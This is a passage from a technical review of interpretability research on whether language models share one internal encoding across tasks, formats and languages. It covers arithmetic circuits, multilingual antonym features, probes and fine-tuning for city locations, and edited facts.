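| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The last column follows from the Jaccard index, since the circuits are the same size. Two random sets would share about 1% of their neurons. The circuits therefore overlap far more than chance predicts, but most of the neurons differ. Models with more overlap in English also solved more of the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result wasn't statistically significant.

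De Varda and colleagues predicted success on individual problems by adding up the attribution scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit. Models were more likely to answer correctly when the total was higher. The median correlation across models was 0.38 in English, which accounts for about 14% of the variation, and slightly lower in Spanish and Italian. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit was hardly involved and could still be wrong when it was strongly involved, so using the circuit seems close to necessary for success in a new format, but not sufficient.

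The team repeated the test with exact patching. They ran the model on the problem with reversed signs, restored the numeric circuit's activations from the original, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. The effect was generally larger on problems the model solved, with a positive correlation in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language. But a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success about as well in English and better in the other two languages. The circuit is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

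These results may seem to conflict with those of Naganna and colleagues, who describe arithmetic as largely independent of format. One difference is that Naganna and colleagues found their circuits using only problems that the models solved, while the models that de Varda and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to most problems in words. When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama-3.1-8B was right 80% of the time in every format, the circuit from each format predicted success in all the others. Models may therefore share a circuit across formats but often fail to use it when the numbers are in words.

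### Arithmetic circuits and language circuits

Overlap between formats is informative only if unrelated tasks overlap less. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made this comparison with ten tasks and five models. They built each circuit from the 2.5% of connections that mattered most, then tested it on every task. In each test, the circuit's connections carried information from the original prompt, and all the others carried information from an altered one. A score of 1 means the circuit restores the full difference between the two prompts, and 0 means none. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B.

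| Circuit found with | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out a formula | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a formula | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for calculation in digits and in words are nearly interchangeable, and neither helps with verb agreement. This is good evidence that the two formats share more than any two tasks would. However, arithmetic and language are only partly separate. The verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation in digits, 40% of the digit circuit's own score.

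The spelling task is a useful control because it uses the same formulas but requires no calculation. Its circuit still scores 0.48 on calculation in digits, so much of the calculation circuit's contribution may be reading the numbers and operators and moving them to the right place. Part of the 0.48 may come from connections that the spelling task doesn't need. When Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuits that scored above 0.85 on their own tasks, the spelling circuits helped less with other tasks.

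In another task, the models had to identify which part of a formula to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". If the models solve a formula step by step, the circuit for this task should also support calculation. In Qwen3-8B, however, it scored only 0.24 on problems in digits, no better than the verb-agreement circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate several terms at once with heuristics. The graph for "(4 + 5) * 3" suggests that Claude calculates an intermediate result, so models may not all handle such formulas the same way.

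### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

Asking the same question in different languages is similar to posing arithmetic in different formats. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt `The opposite of "small" is "` and its equivalents in French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs have a similar structure, in which features for "small" and for antonyms lead to features for saying "large", and features that track the language of the prompt select the word in that language.

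The team edited each of these parts separately. When they suppressed the antonym features and inserted synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Swapping the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

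The edits that came from English and worked in French and Chinese are like entries off the diagonal of a transfer matrix. They show that the model uses a common code for the word and the operation in all three languages. But the team inserted the synonym features at six times their normal activation, and the edit began to work only at about four times. Such a strong edit is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses these features. Like the addition examples, the edits involve separate prompts, so they don't test whether the model uses one stored value to answer several questions.

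The simplified graphs group 27 features as common to several languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence on the answer in that language.

A feature can be equally active in two languages and still have more influence in one. For example, the features for saying "large" often have stronger direct effects on "large" or "big" in English than on the equivalent words in other languages, where more of the effect passes through language-specific features. The pruning threshold can also exaggerate small differences. If pruning removes features with less than 1% of the total influence, a feature with 1.2% in English and 0.9% in French will appear only in the English graph.

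The figure of 20 is therefore stronger evidence that the languages share an encoding than that they use it equally. The figure of 10 may underestimate how much they share, because the graphs omit effects on where attention heads attend, and the antonym features seem to work partly through such effects. Counting readers would thus require the unpruned graphs and a separate edit to each feature in each language.

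In a broader comparison, the team recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translations. The overlap was largest in the middle layers and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. This suggests that larger models share more features between languages, but the comparison doesn't measure how much each feature affects the output.

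## Worked case: city locations and teaching a new city through one task

The tests described so far overwrite a value inside a trained network. An experimenter can also train the network a little further on only one kind of question about a new city, then test it on the other kinds. If the network stores each city's location once, training on the new city's distances should also let it give the city's compass direction from Warsaw.

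### Latitude and longitude in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the locations of places can be decoded from a language model's activations. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places left out of its training data. A probe with a hidden layer explained only slightly more, 93%.

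A model with no map could produce much of this result. If it had one feature for each country, a linear probe could multiply the France feature by the latitude of the middle of France, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. This would put each place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They scored each place by the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true position than the place itself, which would be 50% for random guesses. The average was 7% normally and 16% for places in the left-out country. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence for a learned map, since features for regions that don't follow national borders could have the same effect.

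Even a real map need not have any readers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found linearly decodable coordinates in simple word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word based only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Their theory assumes that two place names i and j appear together with probability

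P_ij = P_i P_j C(distance between i and j),

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two names and C is some function of distance. The embedding vectors then vary in smooth waves across the map, and a linear probe can combine the waves to recover position. These models have no later layers that could turn a location into a distance or a country.

### Whether anything reads the location

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights line up with the probe's directions, and switched off individual ones in the 7-billion-parameter model. Switching off one neuron most worsened predictions of climate codes, as in "tropical monsoon climate (Köppen Am)", while switching off another most worsened predictions of the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". The difference is suggestive, but the paper lists only the ten contexts where predictions worsened most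 for each neuron, and it doesn't test how either neuron responds when a location changes.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the representation of a city's location in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and changed the activation at the last token of the city's name, halfway through the network. Pushing the activation away from the city's true coordinates, as measured by a probe, cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Pushing it towards them raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The large drop is hard to interpret, because 80 steps in a harmful direction may damage much more than the location. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also objects to scoring the model on whether its answers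 are true, since its training rewards probable text rather than truth.

A more specific edit moved the model's internal location for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. Chen and colleagues had trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. After the edit, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan and China fell, as expected if the later layers use the location. But the changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer. Chen and colleagues also tested only countries, so their results don't measure fan-out.

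Other work on space in language models has edited object positions and spatial relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered the encoded position of an object in a described scene, which changed the direction the model named. The edit was made at the final token, just before the answer, so it may have directly made the answer word more likely. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) used prompts about 249 British places and replaced activations for phrases like "two hundred miles from" with those for "near". This changes the relation in the question but not the city's encoded location.

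*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports some evidence against sharing. It trained sparse autoencoders for several families of spatial task and found that only 12% to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between families. But autoencoders can split one variable into several features, so a low overlap doesn't rule out a shared location variable. None of these studies changed a city's location inside the model and then tested distance, direction and country together.

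### Seven tasks on one map

Small models trained from scratch allow much better control. Park's experiments give each city a random number, so the model can learn the city's location only from answers to the tasks. The model is a six-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, and it reads and writes one character at a time. Each task has a million training examples.

The tasks don't all require the same information about the map. For each task, the last column below gives a change to the whole map that would leave every answer the same.

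| Task | Question | Change that makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Mirror reflection |
| Perimeter | How long is the route around several cities? | Mirror reflection |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Reflection or uniform enlargement |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Uniform enlargement |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Doubling the width and halving the height |
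| Inside | Does a city lie within the area that others enclose? | Doubling the width |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | Doubling the width |

Park first trained a separate model on each task. All but the crossing model learned their task, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from each of them. But the arrangements of the cities' vectors looked very different. Training on distance produced long threads, training on angles produced a sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters.

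To compare two models, Park used a measure called centred kernel alignment. For each model, it takes the inner products between the vectors of every pair of cities, after subtracting the average. If K and L are the resulting tables for two models, their similarity is

Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. For models trained on different single tasks, the score was as low as 0.48, even without the failed crossing model. Distance models were the least like the others.

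Park then trained models on two or three tasks at once. The average similarity between models with no task in common rose to about 0.85 in the later layers and was about the same for three tasks as for two. For example, a model trained on distance and triangle area could end up with a map similar to that of a model trained on compass directions and angles. Repeated runs on the same tasks also became more alike.

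This result fits the multitask scaling hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks should become more alike. The last column of the table suggests how this could happen. A model trained only on the inside task could store a map twice as wide as the real one and still answer every question correctly. If it also has to calculate perimeters, it must either learn to correct the distortion each time or store a map with the right proportions, which is more convenient.

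Similarity between two models still doesn't show that the tasks within either model share a variable. Suppose one network stores each city's location once, and a second stores it twice, in identical features that each serve one task. Every inner product is then twice as large in the second network as in the first. The similarity measure ignores overall size, so it gives the two networks a similarity of exactly 1.

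The crossing task provides more direct evidence. A model trained on it alone stayed near chance, and a probe couldn't recover the cities' coordinates. When Park paired crossing with any of the other tasks, the model learned both. Park suggests that the other task builds coordinates that the crossing computation can then use. If crossing needed its own encoding of every city, it's hard to see why learning distances would help.

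Another possible explanation is that training on several tasks shortens the periods in which a model makes no progress, as research that Park cites found. A useful control would pair crossing with a task unrelated to cities. Park could also edit a location found through distance questions and check whether the crossing answers change.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

A model trained on all seven tasks learned every one, and its main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map without a probe. Park used this model to test whether teaching it about a new place through one task would carry over to the others. The new place, Atlantis, was a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, scattered around 35° north and 35° west.

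For each task, Park fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100,000 examples that included at least one Atlantis city. A smaller set of old examples, none of them about Atlantis, kept the model from forgetting the other tasks. Park then asked all seven kinds of question about Atlantis. For tasks with numerical answers, the score was

log(e₀/e) / log(e₀/e_s),

where e₀ is the average error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, e is the error afterwards, and e_s is the model's usual error on real cities. For example, if fine-tuning cuts the error from 1,000 to 100 and the usual error is 10, the score is 0.5.

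Training on angles improved the model's answers about Atlantis in all the tasks. Training on distances taught it to give distances, but that learning didn't carry over to the other tasks. Distances to known cities are enough to locate a new one, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. The similarity between single-task models partly predicted how well learning would spread from one task to another. Park finds this puzzling, because those models had been trained separately, whereas the model that learned about Atlantis had already been trained on all seven tasks together.

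Combining tasks made the effect of distance clearer. Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and checked whether each pair improved performance on other tasks at least as much as the better of its two tasks did alone. For example, if training on angles alone raises the compass score to 0.8 and training on distances alone leaves it at 0, training on both should raise it to 0.8. Several pairs fell clearly short, and all of them included distance. Each pair had as many examples of each task as the single-task runs, so the shortfall wasn't simply due to having fewer examples of the more useful task.

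The activations showed the same pattern. Park trained a probe on real cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning pair included distance as when it didn't. A model that had seen Atlantis from the start of training placed it as accurately as any other city, so a mid-ocean location isn't inherently hard to represent. A model with about four times as many parameters also learned less when the pair included distance.

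### Forward and backward modularity

Park explains these results by distinguishing how a network uses a representation from how training changes it. In the forward pass, the network computes an answer, and several tasks may use the same representation of a city's location. In the backward pass, gradient descent works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. A network can be modular in the forward pass without being modular in the backward pass. For example, training on distances might store Atlantis's location where only the distance task uses it, instead of adding it to the shared map.

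A small hypothetical network shows how this could happen. It answers distance questions with uz + d and compass questions with vz + c. Here z is the city's location, simplified to one number, and u and v are fixed weights that multiply it. The terms d and c are shortcuts, each going directly from the city's name to one kind of answer. Both shortcuts are zero for all the known cities, so the two tasks depend entirely on the shared location.

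A new city starts with z, d and c all at zero, and fine-tuning has to make the distance answer equal 1. The right way to do this is to set z to 1/u. But gradient descent changes z and d together, at rates proportional to u and 1, and it stops as soon as the distance is right. It ends at

z = u/(1 + u²), d = 1/(1 + u²),

so the shared location has moved only a fraction u²/(1 + u²) of the way to its correct value. If u is 3, that fraction is 90%, and the compass task gets nearly the right location. If u is 0.5, it's only 20%. The distance answer is perfect in both cases, and both networks use one shared variable for every city they already knew.

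If what the network learns from one task doesn't spread to the others, that is therefore only weak evidence that the tasks use separate encodings. If it does spread, that is better evidence that the tasks share something, but they may share only an early step in recognising the city, before the network computes separate features. Updating that step could improve several tasks at once, just as replacing a city's name in the prompt changes the answers on all of them.

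Park describes the findings as correlational. They don't show that making the single-task representations more alike would improve fine-tuning, or explain why distance behaves differently. Distance is also the only task Park classes as divergent, meaning its single-task representation has low similarity to the others. With only one example, it's hard to tell whether the problem comes from low similarity or from something else about the distance task. Perimeter is a sum of distances, yet it didn't cause the same problem. Park also didn't edit a city's location in the seven-task model to confirm that all the tasks use it. The evidence for sharing in the forward pass comes from the probe, the visible map and the crossing task.

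### Teaching a new question

Training can also teach a model to answer a new kind of question about situations covered by its earlier training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this to find out which state a model extrapolates from. They fine-tuned it many times on small datasets whose answers depended only on the true state, then compared its predictions on new inputs. If the model extrapolates from the true state, two inputs that lead to the same state should get matching predictions after each fine-tuning.

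Their first example was a transformer trained to predict the orbits of planets almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so they included two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, and the model only had to extrapolate how force changes with distance. They fitted a formula to its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were different, and none resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

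For Othello, the team gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 positions at a time. One score measures how consistently the model labeled move orders that produced the same board. A second measures how well it distinguished different boards. Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. The team also trained models to answer three new questions about the board. The table compares a transformer already trained on Othello with one that started from random weights.

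| Test | Trained on Othello first | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different boards, different labels | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does black have more discs on the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

The first two rows suggest that the Othello model doesn't use the board as a basis for new tasks, although its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The model may therefore extrapolate partly from the set of legal moves, which is all its original training required.

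The last three rows support the opposite conclusion, because earlier training on Othello helped with every new question. A model that encodes each square separately can count discs by adding up the squares, but the labels in the random-label test were assigned to whole boards and have no such simple relation to the squares. That test also used openings that all ended on the same board, so many of its positions had most discs in common. A model that encodes boards square by square would tend to give such positions the same label.

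The edits to Othello-GPT, by contrast, test whether existing computations use the network's representation of the board. A network could pass that test and still learn something new without using that representation, because gradient descent can also use other information, such as the order of the moves.

### Edited facts and their consequences

Language models often learn a new fact without its consequences. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these consequences, which they called ripple effects. For example, a model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. In tests on about 5,000 edits, leading editing methods failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

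The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in the same year, is a more extreme case. Models fine-tuned on sentences like "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" couldn't answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" GPT-4 named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, but it named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Models could answer the reversed question when the original sentence was in the prompt.

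The success of prompting suggests that the models can draw these conclusions and that the problem is how training stores the fact. Park also cites later work in which fine-tuning consistently did worse than prompting at integrating new knowledge. But a model may use different components to read a fact from its prompt than to recall it from its weights, so prompting doesn't show that there was a shared encoding for training to update.

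Missing ripple effects reveal more about sharing than the reversal curse does. Ripple effects resemble the Atlantis experiment, since one change should alter several answers about the same person. The reversal curse concerns a link between two names. Training on a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" may change what early layers add at that name without changing what they add at "*Abyssal Melodies*". The model could have a single encoding of each name and still be unable to go from the second to the first. Ripple effects can also fail because later layers need their own copy of a fact, as with the two-step questions discussed earlier.

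### One belief behind two predictions

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) provide a clearer positive result in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. In each group, one symbol shows the value of a hidden cause, which is equally likely to be plus or minus. Each of the other two shows an effect that matches the cause with probability p. The symbols come in random order, so the model often sees an effect first and has to predict both the cause and the other effect.

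This is the same structure as thirst and the two responses of a rat, so if p is 0.9 and the first effect is plus, the other effect is again plus with probability 0.82. More generally, if the model's probability that the cause is plus is π, its probability for the other effect, σ, should satisfy

2σ − 1 = (2p − 1)(2π − 1).

Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the model's belief about the cause. They moved the activation along it by different amounts and recorded the model's predictions for the cause and the other effect. By the rules of probability, if the cause's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, the other effect's should fall from 0.82 to 0.18. A single edit changed both predictions, and they closely followed this relation over the whole range of edits, most closely when p was 0.9.

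The study also tested whether this mechanism extends to cases the models had not practised. The symbols came in three sets, called contexts, with different values of p. In one context, the models were never trained to predict the cause after both effects had appeared. They still combined the evidence roughly correctly, but they were underconfident when the two effects agreed. This was because the final normalisation step, which normally strengthens the belief when a second effect agrees with the first, worked less well in that context. The encoding of the belief looked the same as in the other two contexts.

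### Separating a missing encoding from a missed one

Two further experiments on Park's seven-task model could help show why distance training failed to spread to other tasks. The first would build a transfer matrix for real cities before any fine-tuning. If a location found through distance questions also controls the model's answers about compass directions and angles, the tasks share an encoding in the forward pass.

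The second experiment would teach the model about Atlantis without changing its weights. For each new city, the experimenter would use only distance questions to train a single vector to insert at the city's number, and then ask the other six kinds of question. With the weights frozen, training can't build a new shortcut from the city's number to a distance. It could still find a direction that affects only distances, so the experimenter should limit the vector to the part of the activations the first experiment identified.

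| Edit to real cities, found through distance | Vector learned from distances | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes all the tasks | Works for all the tasks | One shared location, which ordinary fine-tuning missed |
| Changes all the tasks | Works only for distance | One shared location, but distance questions don't set it correctly |
| Changes only distance | Works only for distance | A separate encoding for distance |
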